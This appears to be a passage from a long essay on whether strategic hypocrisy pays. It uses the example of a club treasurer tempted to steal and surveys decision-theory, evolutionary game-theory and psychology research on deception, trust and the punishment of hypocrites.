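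She may still resemble other would-be hypocrites. Suppose that her club belongs to a league of twenty, and that the other nineteen treasurers are considering the same theft in the same way. Stealing would gain her 3 points, but with a 1% chance of being caught, she would lose an average of 1.9 points of her own future trust, so she expects to come out 1.1 points ahead. If all the others steal too, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of them is caught. If a scandal at another club would make her own members more suspicious and lose her 10 points, the others' thefts would reduce her expected total by another 1.7 points, leaving her 0.6 points worse off on average than if nobody stole.

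A causal decision theorist would tell her to ignore the 1.7 points, because her choice doesn't affect whether the other treasurers steal. Under functional decision theory, she should count those points and be honest if the others reason as she does.

She will probably object that she is cleverer than the other nineteen. She may be right, but some of them will think the same of themselves. Her rule may be something like "steal if you are sure that you can hide it", and clumsy people can be sure too. To judge this rule by its results, she has to include the thefts of everyone who applies it badly. She avoids this problem only if she has good evidence of her own ability and the others lack such evidence of theirs, because the same reasoning would then support stealing for her and honesty for them. Whether the argument from shared reasoning succeeds therefore depends on premise 6.

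### Choosing as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a policy he calls integrity, for people who want to judge acts by their consequences and still be trustworthy. When he considers an act, he pretends that choosing it would make everyone know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to share a friend's secret, he takes into account that a friend who had known he would share it would usually never have told him. This pretence can contradict what he has seen, since the friend did tell him.

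Christiano argues that people base their expectations of him on things such as his past conduct, his reputation, what similar people have done, his manner, and their own reasoning about him. Each of these gives him some reason to behave well. He does not believe that his choices change the past, but pretending that everyone already knew what he would choose is a simple way to approximate the combined effect of these reasons. Some of them count only because he uses a decision theory closely related to functional decision theory. He also finds integrity much easier than working out when he could get away with something.

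Christiano's policy allows some exceptions to keeping one's word. He says he would probably lie if someone asked him a question and refusing to answer would itself reveal a secret. He publishes these exceptions so that people know what to expect from him, which a strategic hypocrite could hardly do.

Christiano expects people to react more strongly to breaches that are almost impossible to detect, which a hypocrite might otherwise think safe. If someone has only a 5% chance of catching a breach, he thinks catching it should change her opinion of the culprit about ten times as much as if the chance had been 50%. Because she rarely sees such breaches, she learns more from each one and needs a larger penalty to deter them.

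This is plausible over a certain range, but the treasurer has only 190 points of trust to lose. If the members took away 4 points for a breach they had a 50% chance of discovering, they would have to take away 40 at 5% and 200 at 1% to keep the expected penalty the same. Below about 1%, even losing all her trust would not make up for the lower risk of discovery, and the members would also need fines or some other punishment.

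A treasurer who adopted integrity might still not get its full benefit. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that we trust someone who abhors lying more easily than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. People may likewise be suspicious of anyone who acts with integrity only because it is useful. The treasurer therefore has a reason to become someone who hates stealing if the members can tell the difference, but if they can't, she can do without integrity too.

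Christiano thinks integrity would have no selfish point only in an extreme case, where nobody could observe the act, notice anything in the person's manner, or know anything about how she makes decisions. The treasurer's last forty pounds may come close, since she is leaving the country and the members have never understood her well. Christiano would probably still bank the money for the members. He says that if perfect integrity is best for society and nearly perfect integrity is best for him, he will gladly give up the small difference, partly because he cares about the people around him. The knave, who does not care about them in this way, wants only that difference.

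## Populations in which some can deceive others

The treasurer's policy works because most of the people around her are honest. But if it makes her better off, others may adopt it too, by copying her or working it out for themselves. Premise 7, that people go on trusting even though such agents exist, is easier to believe if the league has one dishonest treasurer than if it has ten.

Evolutionary game theorists study this kind of question with models in which strategies that earn more become more common, through imitation or inheritance. The individuals in these models don't have to think about what will happen to society.

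### When deceivers multiply

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a population in which helping someone takes c points from the helper and gives the other person b points. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Open defectors never help anyone. Deceivers never help either, but they give up some points to hide it. Conditional cooperators mistakenly help open defectors in a fraction s of their meetings. They fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, and they make the same mistakes with the deceivers they do recognise, so they help deceivers in a fraction q + s − qs of meetings.

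In their graphs, McNally and Jackson set b at 1.5, c at 0.5 and s at 0.2. Suppose also that deceivers lose 0.2 points per round by maintaining a disguise. If everyone is a conditional cooperator, each person earns 1 point per round. A single deceiver whose disguise works 80% of the time gets help in 84% of her meetings and earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.2 = 1.06 points. Deceivers therefore spread until they have replaced all the cooperators. They then have nobody left to deceive, but still lose points by maintaining their disguises. Open defectors avoid that loss, so they replace the deceivers, and nobody cooperates. If the disguise works only half the time, the first deceiver earns 0.7 points and the policy never spreads.

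Deceivers can last only if people get better at spotting them as they become more common, because otherwise they destroy the trust they depend on. In McNally and Jackson's simplest version, the share of disguises that fail equals the share of deceivers in the population. With the same numbers, the population can then settle at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both kinds earn about 0.56 points, much less than people earn in an honest population.

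These deceivers are cruder than Hume's knave because they never help anyone. Each knave who cheats one time in five does less damage, so a population could probably contain more knaves before trust collapsed.

### Heller and Mohlin's model

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve together with what people want, whereas McNally and Jackson's deceivers do not choose how skilful to be.

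A person's type in their model consists of her preferences and her cognitive level. Her preferences need not match the points she earns. For example, she may prefer to cooperate with a cooperator even though defecting would earn her more. Cognitive levels are numbered from 1 upwards. Level 1 carries no penalty, and each higher level carries a larger penalty than the one below it. Heller and Mohlin justify the penalty on the grounds that brain tissue uses a lot of energy and that people who practise deception have less time to learn other things.

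People meet at random and play a game such as Ann and Ben's. If one player has a higher level, she has some chance of deceiving the other. When she succeeds, she sees exactly what he wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. He then does whatever suits him best given that belief. If he likes to return cooperation, she can convince him that she will cooperate, and then defect.

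If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, each sees the other's preferences. They then play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither would prefer to change only his own. Two people who like to return cooperation can cooperate, and either can defect against someone who plainly wants to exploit them.

Types that earn more points, after a deduction for their cognitive level, become more common. Heller and Mohlin call a population stable if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences and levels, would do better than the people already there.

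Their first main result is that every meeting in a stable population ends in the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total of points. They prove this for generic games, in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff or the two players the same total. Ann and Ben's game is generic, and its efficient outcome is for both to keep the rule.

A population in which everyone defects cannot last. Suppose a few newcomers defect against everyone else but cooperate with each other, which they can do because people of the same level read each other's preferences. They earn as much as the others in most meetings and more when they meet their own kind, so they spread. Economists call this a secret handshake. A population could instead contain two groups that cooperate internally but not with each other. But if one group grows slightly by chance, its members meet their own kind more often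 and earn more. The group then grows further, so this mixture cannot last either.

Once everyone cooperates with everyone, a high cognitive level brings no advantage and still carries a penalty, so a person with a lower level would do better. In the stable states of generic games, therefore, everyone has the lowest cognitive level, and nobody can deceive anybody. This is a problem for the argument for hypocrisy, which needs a population where trust is widespread and a few people have the skill to exploit it, because no such population is stable in these games.

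### The effective cost of deception

The second main result concerns when a cooperative population is stable. Let g be the deviation gain, the most that someone can add to her payoff by breaking the rule while the other person keeps it. A newcomer at level n pays k_n for her ability and deceives a level-1 person with probability q_n. She does no better than the honest people around her if

q_n × g ≤ k_n, or equivalently g ≤ k_n / q_n.

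This has to hold for every level above the first, so it is enough to check the level with the lowest ratio. Heller and Mohlin call that ratio the effective cost of deception. Cooperation is stable if and only if the deviation gain is no larger than the effective cost.

Suppose that the deviation gain is 0.3, and that a higher level has a cost of 0.1 and lets a player deceive others a quarter of the time. The effective cost is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which exceeds the deviation gain, so cooperation survives. A deceiver would gain only 0.075 on average, less than the 0.1 cost. If the same level lets her deceive others half the time, the effective cost falls to 0.2. She then gains 0.15 on average, more than the 0.1 cost, so deceivers spread and cooperation is not stable.

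A population that is safe from moderately clever cheats may still be open to cleverer ones. Suppose level 2 costs 0.1 and deceives a quarter of the time, while level 3 costs 0.14 and deceives half the time. Dividing cost by success rate gives an effective cost of 0.4 for level 2 and 0.28 for level 3, so level 3 is worthwhile even though level 2 is not. The reverse can also happen, because costs rise without limit while the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

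The result also requires that players can punish someone whose deception fails, leaving that person with less than the cooperative payoff. In Ann and Ben's game, they can do this by defecting, which leaves the other player with at most 1 point instead of 2.

In the model, deception is very safe in one respect, because a deceiver knows whether she has succeeded before she acts and can cooperate with anyone who has seen through her. The treasurer has to take the forty pounds before finding out whether the deception worked. If a failed attempt lowered a deceiver's payoff by 0.2, one who succeeded half the time would gain only 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 on average. That is less than the 0.1 she gives up to have the ability to deceive, so cooperation would be stable again. Heller and Mohlin likewise expect their stable states to survive if deception is less powerful than they assume.

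When the deviation gain is larger than the effective cost, a generic game has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin leave open what happens then, but they conjecture an endless cycle. Nearly everyone is simple and cooperative for a while, then cleverer people appear and cooperation declines, and eventually the simple cooperators return. Hypocrisy would benefit people only in some phases of this cycle, and most of all early in the decline, when there are still plenty of people to exploit.

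### What the result depends on

The secret handshake works only if people of the same level can read each other at least some of the time. In the main model they always can. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Mohlin (2015) also considered the case where they never can. Newcomers who want to cooperate then cannot recognize each other, and a population in which everyone defects can be stable.

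In the 2019 version, Heller and Mohlin consider the more realistic case in between, where people see a partner's type with some probability below 1 when neither has deceived the other. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then never stable by their definition, however costly deception is. Universal defection is not stable either, unless that probability is zero. This makes the model hard to use against the knave, because Gauthier's translucent people are in this position. However, a population with no stable state can still contain a lot of cooperation. Heller and Mohlin suggest that a weaker definition of stability, or a study of how populations change over time, might suit such cases better.

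The other important assumption is that a single scale measures both deceiving people and seeing through them. Heller and Mohlin think this is a reasonable approximation because both abilities depend on understanding other minds, but they admit the two are probably not identical. Bond and DePaulo found that people differ more as liars than as lie detectors, which suggests that a person's skill at one can differ from their skill at the other.

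Separate scales for deceiving and detecting would probably make things easier for a hypocrite at first. She could develop the ability to deceive without also developing the ability to detect, so she would give up less. But she would also be easier to cheat than in the model, where two deceivers of equal skill always see through each other and neither loses anything to the other. A treasurer who lies well but judges people badly might lose the forty pounds to a dishonest builder.

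The main result stays much the same even if simpler people sometimes deceive cleverer ones, as long as this is rare enough.

The model also assumes that everyone gives up the same amount of payoff for a given level of skill. Someone with a natural talent might give up only 0.02 for a skill that requires others to give up 0.1. If the skill works a quarter of the time and the deviation gain is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.075. She would benefit, but anyone without her talent who copied her would lose, so her policy would not spread. She is the kind of person premise 5 describes, and a population that is stable against imitators can still be vulnerable to her.

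### Mixtures of clever and simple people

Outside generic games, clever and simple people can coexist. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so players gain nothing by cooperating. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Suppose also that being at the second level reduces a person's score by 1 and lets them always deceive people at the first, while being at the third reduces it by more than 2. Heller and Mohlin show that a population with 90% at the second level and 10% at the first can then be stable. Everyone averages −0.9 points, almost as bad as losing every game. Clever people beat simple ones, but the point they win only offsets the point they lose by being clever.

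Heller and Mohlin also describe a mixture in which people treat their own kind well and exploit everyone else, which requires preferences that depend on the other person's type. In the game, two people who share get 1 point each and two who grab get nothing. Someone who grabs from a sharer gets 1 + g points and leaves the sharer with 1 − l. Suppose g is 0.6, l is 0.2, and deception always succeeds, and that being at the second level takes away 0.4 points and being at the third takes away 0.9. Half the population can then be at the first level and half at the second, with everyone earning 0.9 points on average.

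This kind of mixture is possible only if the exploiter's gain, g, is at least as large as the victim's loss, l. Stealing money barely meets this condition, because the treasurer gains the same forty pounds that the members lose. If the theft also spoils a season's plans or makes members less willing to pay their subscriptions, they lose more than she gains, and the mixture would not last.

Heller's *Three steps ahead* (2015) finds a different mixture, based on foresight. People play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and don't know at first when it will end. Some find out only in the last round, and others with two, three or more rounds to go. Each player has a probability p of noticing how far ahead the other can see. In each round, both players earn A points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns A + 1 and the other player earns nothing.

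If p is neither too high nor too low, a stable population can consist of people who look one step ahead and people who look three steps ahead. Everyone cooperates until the end is near. The one-step players defect only in the last round. The three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they notice that their opponent is also a three-step player. The share of three-step players is

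(1 − k) / (p(A − 1)),

where k is what it costs to look three steps ahead. If A is 4, k is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the share is 60%.

Short-sighted players survive because others can sometimes recognise them as short-sighted. A three-step player who recognises a short-sighted player knows that he won't defect early, and so gains by cooperating with him for an extra round. When two three-step players recognise each other, they stop cooperating sooner and both do worse. If p rises to 0.7, the three-step share falls to about 43%. Above 0.75 the balance breaks down, as players compete to defect ever earlier. It also breaks down below 0.4, because short-sighted players are recognised too rarely to benefit.

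Heller's result applies only to populations that start by cooperating. The same game has other stable states, including one in which everybody always defects. But the result still weakens the idea behind premise 4 that more foresight is always an advantage. Someone who can see exactly when betrayal will benefit her may do no better than someone who can't, if others can tell the two apart.

A player who can plan further ahead than others would naturally like to hide that ability. When Heller lets players fake their ability without effort, everyone defects from the first round. When faking takes effort, and effort also helps players detect fakes, a mixture of simple players and players who plan three steps ahead can again be stable. The simple players make no effort and behave as they seem, while the three-step players put effort into passing as simple. Of these models, this one is the closest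 to strategic hypocrisy, because the three-step players keep the rule for a long time, look harmless, and cheat near the end. Once their effort is subtracted, they earn the same on average as the simple players they imitate.

### When catching open cheats helps hidden ones

*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) builds on McNally and Jackson's model. Its population contains conditional cooperators, open defectors, and deceivers who give up some of their payoff for a disguise that always fools cooperators. Cooperators recognise an open defector with some probability, which Szolnoki and Perc vary.

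The players occupy a large square grid. Each plays with the four nearest neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who are doing better. Under many conditions, the three kinds replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Cooperators who are good at spotting open defectors replace them, and deceivers then replace the cooperators. Open defectors replace the deceivers, because a disguise lowers a player's payoff and brings no benefit among players who never cooperate anyway.

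Deceivers can become more common when disguise reduces their payoff more. The larger reduction keeps their numbers down at first, but this leaves open defectors with less territory to invade, and the open defectors die out before the deceivers do. Without these rivals, the deceivers do better than before. If the reduction keeps growing, they disappear too. In one set of simulations, where defecting against a cooperator earned 1.3 points and mutual cooperation earned 1, only cooperators survived once disguise reduced a deceiver's payoff by more than about 0.4 and cooperators recognised at least 27% of open defectors.

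Getting better at recognising open defectors does not always help cooperators either. In some simulations it reduced the number of open defectors but left the number of cooperators almost unchanged, because deceivers replaced the open defectors. Similarly, a sports club that dismissed every treasurer whose books did not balance would remove careless thieves, but might replace them with thieves who can make the books balance.

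The comparison is limited because agents in the simulation never learn to detect deceivers, whereas McNally and Jackson's cooperators get better at detecting them as deception spreads.

### Hanson's conjecture about large brains

In *Homo Hypocritus*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that humans may owe their large brains to hypocrisy. Many researchers think that primates evolved large brains to manage alliances and rivalries within their groups. But anthropologists report that nomadic foragers enforce norms of sharing and non-violence, and punish anyone who tries to dominate others. Hanson asks why people would need such large brains for politics if everyone gets a fair share.

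He answers that norms have vague edges. People can do well by acting where no norm applies, staying just short of a violation, influencing whether witnesses report them, arguing that what they did was allowed, or agreeing with allies on how to interpret it. The treasurer might charge the club for petrol on a trip that was partly to see her sister. She would not need to hide this if she could persuade the committee that the trip was club business.

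Hanson points out that clear and simple rules would make this kind of skill much less useful, yet people often prefer rules that need judgement. He gives the example of foragers' incest rules, which are often complicated and forbid far more partners than genetics requires. He also thinks that people bend rules largely without realising it. The biologist Robert Trivers thought that such self-deception makes deception harder to detect. It would also distinguish Hanson's rule-benders from strategic hypocrites, who know what they are doing.

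Hanson presents this as a conjecture, discussing what would follow "if true". McNally and Jackson offer some indirect evidence. They compared 24 species of non-human primates, scoring each by how many of three cooperative behaviours it showed: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Observers had recorded more deception in the more cooperative species, even after McNally and Jackson allowed for brain size and how much research each species had attracted. This fits the idea that cooperation gives animals more to gain by cheating. But brain size had no clear effect of its own, and one would expect it to if large brains were mainly for deception. The records are also mostly anecdotes, and the animals may not have meant to deceive anyone.

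Heller and Mohlin's result creates another difficulty for Hanson. In a stable state of a generic game, everyone would have the lowest level of cleverness. Heller and Mohlin accept that, in their model, people can therefore keep growing cleverer to outwit each other only out of equilibrium or in non-generic games. Hanson could reply that human evolution never reached equilibrium, or that arguments over vague norms resemble rock-paper-scissors more than the prisoner's dilemma.

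### What spreads and what pays for one person

A policy can benefit the person who follows it without spreading. If the treasurer has no children and nobody ever learns what she did, she can profit from her thefts for forty years and the policy will disappear when she dies. A habit can also spread because people who have it leave more descendants or imitators, even if they would rather be without it. Heller and Mohlin separate benefit from spread in their model, where people act on their preferences and the points they earn determine only which types become common.

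Cooperation can collapse if enough people deceive others, but that gives a selfish person little reason to be honest. One more deceiver among a thousand people hardly changes how much trust there is. She can ignore what would happen if everyone did the same, unless shared reasoning ties other people's choices to hers.

At a stable mixture, though, the two questions have nearly the same answer for an ordinary person who cares only about points. In a preprint of *Three Steps Ahead*, Heller (2014) notes that people could reach his mixture by passively following their types, but that it also holds if some deliberately maximise their payoffs. Each type earns the same, so nobody gains by switching between honesty and hypocrisy.

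An unusually good deceiver still gains. In McNally and Jackson's mixture of 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers, the typical disguise works 68% of the time. If the treasurer's works 90% of the time, she earns about 0.74 points while everyone else earns 0.56. She would earn 1.18 as the only deceiver in an honest population. Her lead over honest people is about 0.18 points in both cases, but the other deceivers lower her payoff by 0.44. She therefore has a selfish reason to want strict audits at the league's other clubs but not at her own.

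## Trust, signals and the punishment of hypocrites

In evolutionary models such as Heller and Mohlin's, a population adjusts to deceivers only as some types of people become more common than others. Members of a sports club can adjust faster. They know a thief would claim to be honest, so they can discount what treasurers say about themselves and agree to harshly punish anyone they catch stealing. Premise 7 is true only if members still trust treasurers after these adjustments.

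### When anyone can claim to be sincere

In *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, Matthew Jeffers and Alexander Schaefer ask why people condemn hypocrites. They find the practice odd in two ways. First, good words normally count in someone's favour, so we might say of a shoplifter that at least he defends human rights, yet a man who praises veganism and eats meat seems worse than one who just eats meat. Second, people who see nothing wrong with eating meat, or with praising veganism, still object to someone doing both. Jeffers and Schaefer think both oddities make sense if the purpose of condemning hypocrites is to keep people's moral claims believable.

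Their example is a vegan organisation with a comfortable job to fill. The employer wants a sincere vegan, but omnivores would like the job too. Only the applicant knows which type she is. She signals by telling the employer either that she is a vegan or that she sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and he then decides whether to hire her. The table lists her payoff first and his second. The number a, between 0 and 1, is his payoff from leaving the job unfilled.

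| | He hires her | He does not hire her |
|---|---|---|
| **She is a sincere vegan** | 1, 1 | 0, a |
| **She is an omnivore** | 1, 0 | 0, a |

Let v be the share of applicants who are sincere vegans. Jeffers and Schaefer call this share p, but they also use p earlier for the chance of meeting someone who flouts the norm, and here p already stands for the detection probability.

If applicants can lie without penalty, the employer cannot learn who is vegan by asking. If he hired only those who claimed to be vegan, every omnivore would make the same claim. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which honest and dishonest types send the same signal. He can only go by the share of sincere vegans among all applicants, so he hires if his average payoff from hiring, v, is greater than his payoff from not hiring, a.

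Suppose a is 0.6. If 70% of applicants are sincere, he hires whoever applies and gets 0.7 on average, although 30% of his hires are omnivores. If only 50% are sincere, he hires nobody and gets 0.6, and the sincere vegans miss out on a job they deserved. If he could tell the types apart, he would average 0.88 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Premise 7 can therefore be true even if nobody punishes hypocrites. People will keep trusting each other, even though they know some are lying, as long as honest people are common enough and the alternative to trust is bad enough. For example, a club that cannot function without a treasurer will accept a considerable risk of getting a dishonest one.

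### A penalty for false claims

Jeffers and Schaefer then add a penalty, c, for anyone who claims to be something she is not. An omnivore who lies and is hired now gets 1 − c, while one who tells the truth gets 0. If c is below 1, lying is still worthwhile and the employer is no better informed than before. If c is above 1, omnivores do better by telling the truth, whatever the employer does. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types send different signals, and he can safely hire everyone who says she is a vegan. If c is exactly 1, an omnivore who expects to be hired is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and several outcomes are possible.

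The threshold is this sharp only because the employer hires either all or none of the self-declared vegans. A weak penalty can do some good if he hires only some of them. Suppose c is 0.5, half of the applicants are sincere, and he hires a random half of those who claim to be vegans. An omnivore then expects to get 0 whether or not she lies. In one equilibrium, a third of the omnivores tell the truth, and sincere vegans have a 50% chance of a job that nobody would have offered them otherwise.

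Jeffers and Schaefer point out that the same punishment hurts people who care a lot about their reputation more than those who don't, so any realistic penalty will deter some hypocrites and not others. They expect a society that condemns hypocrites to have more trust than one that does not, but not to be free of hypocrisy.

### A penalty that deters only the clumsy

People also differ in how likely they are to be found out, which matters more for premise 5. Jeffers and Schaefer observe that a severe enough punishment can deter hypocrites even when detection is unlikely, but they do not work out what happens when some people are much harder to detect than others. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

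Suppose the job is worth 1 point and exposure as a hypocrite carries a penalty of 10 points. An ordinary omnivore who claimed to be a vegan would have a 20% chance of exposure. Her expected penalty would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the job is worth, so she tells the truth. A skilled concealer has only a 5% chance of exposure, so her expected penalty is 0.5. She lies and gains 0.5 points on average. Anyone whose chance of exposure is below 10% will lie. This is the treasurer's break-even calculation with a fixed penalty in place of lost trust.

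The skilled concealer does better because other people face the penalty. Suppose that half of all applicants are sincere vegans, 40% are ordinary omnivores and 10% are omnivores who are good at hiding it. Without a penalty, everyone claims to be a vegan, the employer hires nobody, and the concealer gets nothing. With the penalty, the ordinary omnivores tell the truth. Five in six of those who still claim to be vegans are sincere, so the employer hires them all, and the concealer gets her payoff of 0.5. His average payoff also rises, from 0.6 to 0.74. He would stop hiring only if skilled concealers made up more than a third of all applicants.

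This supports premise 7. If the members are known to treat thieves harshly, clumsy thieves will not apply to be treasurer, and the members will be right to trust those who do apply. The club's harshness therefore helps a gifted thief, because the members are more trusting of whoever becomes treasurer.

A higher penalty could deter people who are unlikely to be caught. It would have to exceed 20 points for someone with a 5% chance of being caught, and 100 points for someone with a 1% chance. Jeffers and Schaefer advise against raising it without limit, because blaming and punishing people does harm, and harsher punishment does more. They think a society should deter hypocrisy only up to the point where further deterrence would do more harm than good.

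Some of that harm falls on honest people. Jeffers and Schaefer mention in passing that people are sometimes falsely accused, or sincerely change their minds. Suppose a sincere vegan has a 2% chance of being wrongly exposed as a hypocrite. A penalty of 21 points would take 0.42 points from her on average, and she would still want the job. A penalty of 101 points would take about 2, which is more than the job is worth, so she would not apply. A penalty can deter a hypocrite without driving away honest people only if the hypocrite is more likely to be exposed than an honest person is to be wrongly accused. That may not be true of a hypocrite who is good enough at hiding it. Better checks would do more good than harsher penalties, provided they catch more hypocrites without producing more false accusations.

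People also accuse each other of hypocrisy for reasons that have little to do with trust. Al Gore's large house and flights attract criticism mainly from right-wing commentators, who normally have no objection to either. According to Jeffers and Schaefer, such attacks may still deter other politicians from insincere moralising, whatever the critics' motives. But Jeffers and Schaefer worry that constant opportunistic accusations will reduce trust, and suggest giving extra credit to people who expose hypocrites on their own side. The accusations probably persist because they work. In two studies with 962 participants, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found that people blame someone more for damaging the environment if that person has spoken out for climate protection than if they have said nothing.

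### Why people resent hypocrites

People might condemn hypocrites for their false signals, their inconsistency or their weak self-control, or because knowingly doing wrong seems worse than doing it in ignorance. Jillian Jordan and her colleagues designed the five experiments in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* to separate these explanations.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a first study in which 619 people read four stories, about an athlete taking banned drugs, a student cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, an employee missing a team deadline, and an unfaithful member of a hiking club. Either the main character or somebody else condemned the misconduct, and only some readers learned how the main character behaved. Condemning the misconduct made the main character seem better, but only to readers who did not know how he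 behaved. So people treat condemnation as evidence of how the speaker behaves, and ignore it once they have better evidence.

This explains what a hypocrite gains by condemning others, and later experiments suggest that people resent him for gaining it dishonestly. In the fourth experiment, some characters condemned a kind of misconduct but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Readers judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never condemned it. The honest hypocrites were as inconsistent as ordinary hypocrites and knew as well that their conduct was wrong, so neither inconsistency nor knowingly doing wrong can be the main reason people dislike hypocrites.

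Readers did not seem to be rewarding candour in general. In the fifth experiment, they did not forgive a hypocrite who admitted to different but equally serious misconduct. An admission seems to help only if it corrects the false impression that the condemnation gave. A treasurer who condemns theft but admits that she drives too fast will therefore get no credit for the admission when the members find out that she took the forty pounds.

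These results fit the signalling model well, but they come from judgements about characters in short stories. People may be less forgiving of an honest hypocrite who has taken money from them. People can also call someone a hypocrite without blaming them much. The students in Alicke and colleagues' study often applied the word to people who were open about their failings, but the researchers asked only whether the word applied, and some students may not have thought much worse of those people. Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude in a later review, *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, that hypocrites sometimes, but not always, seem more immoral than other wrongdoers.

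### Admitting to a lower standard

An honest hypocrite still endorses the standard she breaks, and people judge her much less harshly than someone who says the standard is too strict. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people, using written scenarios and games played for money. Some speakers said that lying is never okay and others said that it is sometimes okay, and then both told equivalent lies. Participants judged the speakers who had said "never" to be more moral, even though those speakers had contradicted themselves and few participants thought that lying is always wrong. In five of the studies, the difference was between about a third and seven-tenths of a standard deviation.

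The participants seem to have cared more about what the speakers would do next than about whether they were consistent. They took the strict statement as a sign that the speaker would usually be honest in future, despite the lie. Huppert and colleagues also found that people, including US government officials they surveyed, expect this reaction. They give the example of Hillary Clinton, whom many people called a liar during the 2016 presidential campaign for being frank about how politics works, after it came out that she thought politicians had to tell different audiences different things.

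In Jeffers and Schaefer's model, a large enough penalty for a false claim makes telling the truth more attractive, but these participants punished the truth more. A treasurer who told the members that borrowing from the cash box is sometimes fine might lose more of their trust than if she swore never to touch it and was once caught doing so. The comparison with lying is not exact, because nearly everyone tells small lies and can think of good ones, while few people think that treasurers should sometimes steal. But where people privately accept some exceptions to a norm, punishing those who admit it gives everyone a reason to profess the norm more strictly than they believe it.

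### When the worst people look the best

What people infer can also limit hypocrisy, even when nobody is ever exposed. *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, a 2022 paper by the economists Alice Hallman and Daniel Spiro (not the 2015 work of the same title on hypocritical preachers), describes a society where the people who look most virtuous are a mixture of the best and the worst.

Each person in their model has a private type, t, between 0 and 1. Type 0 is the one that society admires most, and type 1 is the one it most despises. She chooses a public stance, x, on the same scale, and her payoff is

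u = g(t − x) + λs(x).

The first term is what she loses by misrepresenting herself, which grows with the distance between t and x. In the second, s(x) is the esteem people give to anyone who takes stance x. It depends on the average type of everyone who takes that stance, since nobody can see an individual's type. The number λ is the weight she gives to esteem.

Who pretends, and how much, depends on how the loss from pretending grows. In an earlier model by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, each further step away from one's true type hurts more than the last. Small pretences therefore hurt little, so people who are already close to the norm conform to it fully, and those far from it do not. Hallman and Spiro assume the opposite, that the first step hurts most and later ones add little, so someone who pretends at all may as well pretend to be perfect.

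Suppose a league has equal numbers of scrupulous, careless and dishonest treasurers. A treasurer loses 0.8 points by pretending to be one step better than she is, and 1 point by pretending to be two steps better. She loses 0.625 points of esteem if she is known as careless, and 1.25 if she is known as dishonest. A careless treasurer will not pretend to be scrupulous, because she would lose 0.8 points to save at most 0.625. For the same reason, a dishonest treasurer will not pretend to be merely careless. But she will pretend to be scrupulous, because she would lose 1 point to save as much as 1.25.

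As more dishonest treasurers pretend to be scrupulous, people become more suspicious of anyone who looks scrupulous. This continues until one in five scrupulous-looking treasurers is dishonest. Looking scrupulous then loses a treasurer 0.25 points of esteem. At that level, pretending saves a dishonest treasurer 1 point and takes 1 point from her, so she does equally well either way. A quarter of the dishonest treasurers pretend. Everyone knows these proportions, but not which of the scrupulous-looking treasurers are frauds.

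Trust survives in this society, but it is weaker, even toward honest people. People still think better of someone who looks scrupulous than of someone who is openly careless, much as Huppert and colleagues' participants preferred the speakers with strict standards. If everyone cares more about esteem, more of the worst people pretend, but Hallman and Spiro prove that people never all take the same stance. If everyone took the best-looking stance, it would bring only average esteem, and people who are better than average would gain by showing what they are.

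Hallman and Spiro mention a former Swedish police chief who campaigned for women's rights for years before a court convicted him of rape and other sex offences. Such cases are memorable, so they are weak evidence of how common this kind of hypocrisy is. Hallman and Spiro also cite experiments in which people roll a die in private and get more money for reporting a higher number. Those who lie tend to claim the highest number. That fits a loss from lying that grows quickly for small lies and more slowly for larger ones, though the highest number also pays the most.

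Their assumption seems right for only some pretences. Once the treasurer keeps false accounts, making them perfect may take little more effort than making them passable. But someone who secretly loves meat and has to eat with vegans every day probably finds each further restriction harder than the last, so Bernheim's model would describe her better.

### Room for people who are trying to improve

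Hostility to hypocrites may also silence people who mean well. In the blog post *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, Abram Demski argues that this hostility makes no allowance for people who are still working on their faults. Demski has no driving licence and so hesitates to advise others to get one, although lacking a licence has almost nothing to do with whether the advice is good. When friends admit that they do not follow their own advice, Demski instinctively believes it about half as much, but on reflection this usually seems unjustified. People often know what would be best before they manage to do it, so if they may recommend only what they already practise, they cannot say much about how to do better.

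Demski would rather deal with the real problems directly, by calling out unfairness and holding powerful people to account. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth similarly argues in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* that endlessly looking for contradictions distorts the problems people are trying to solve.

One reader replied that Demski was assuming a world of cooperative people with a few unfortunate flaws. This reader thought that in any group of more than about twenty, some people will lie and manipulate others to raise their own standing. The reader argued that people gain status by calling for a difficult virtue, and that those who don't practise it steal that status from people who do. Another commenter doubted that people could replace the instinct against hypocrisy with case-by-case reasoning without sometimes doing worse, since the instinct picks up several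 warning signs at once.

Demski later conceded part of this. Advice about driving licences is a claim about what would be useful, but a statement about how everyone should behave can also be an attempt to set rules that suit the speaker. Pointing out the hypocrisy may be the only way to object to such rules in public. The philosophers Isserow and Klein give a related reason to watch for hypocrites, which is that they have undermined their own claim to moral authority. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* reports that people who blame others for what they do themselves tend to be less motivated to help, which is some evidence that suspicion of hypocrites is warranted.

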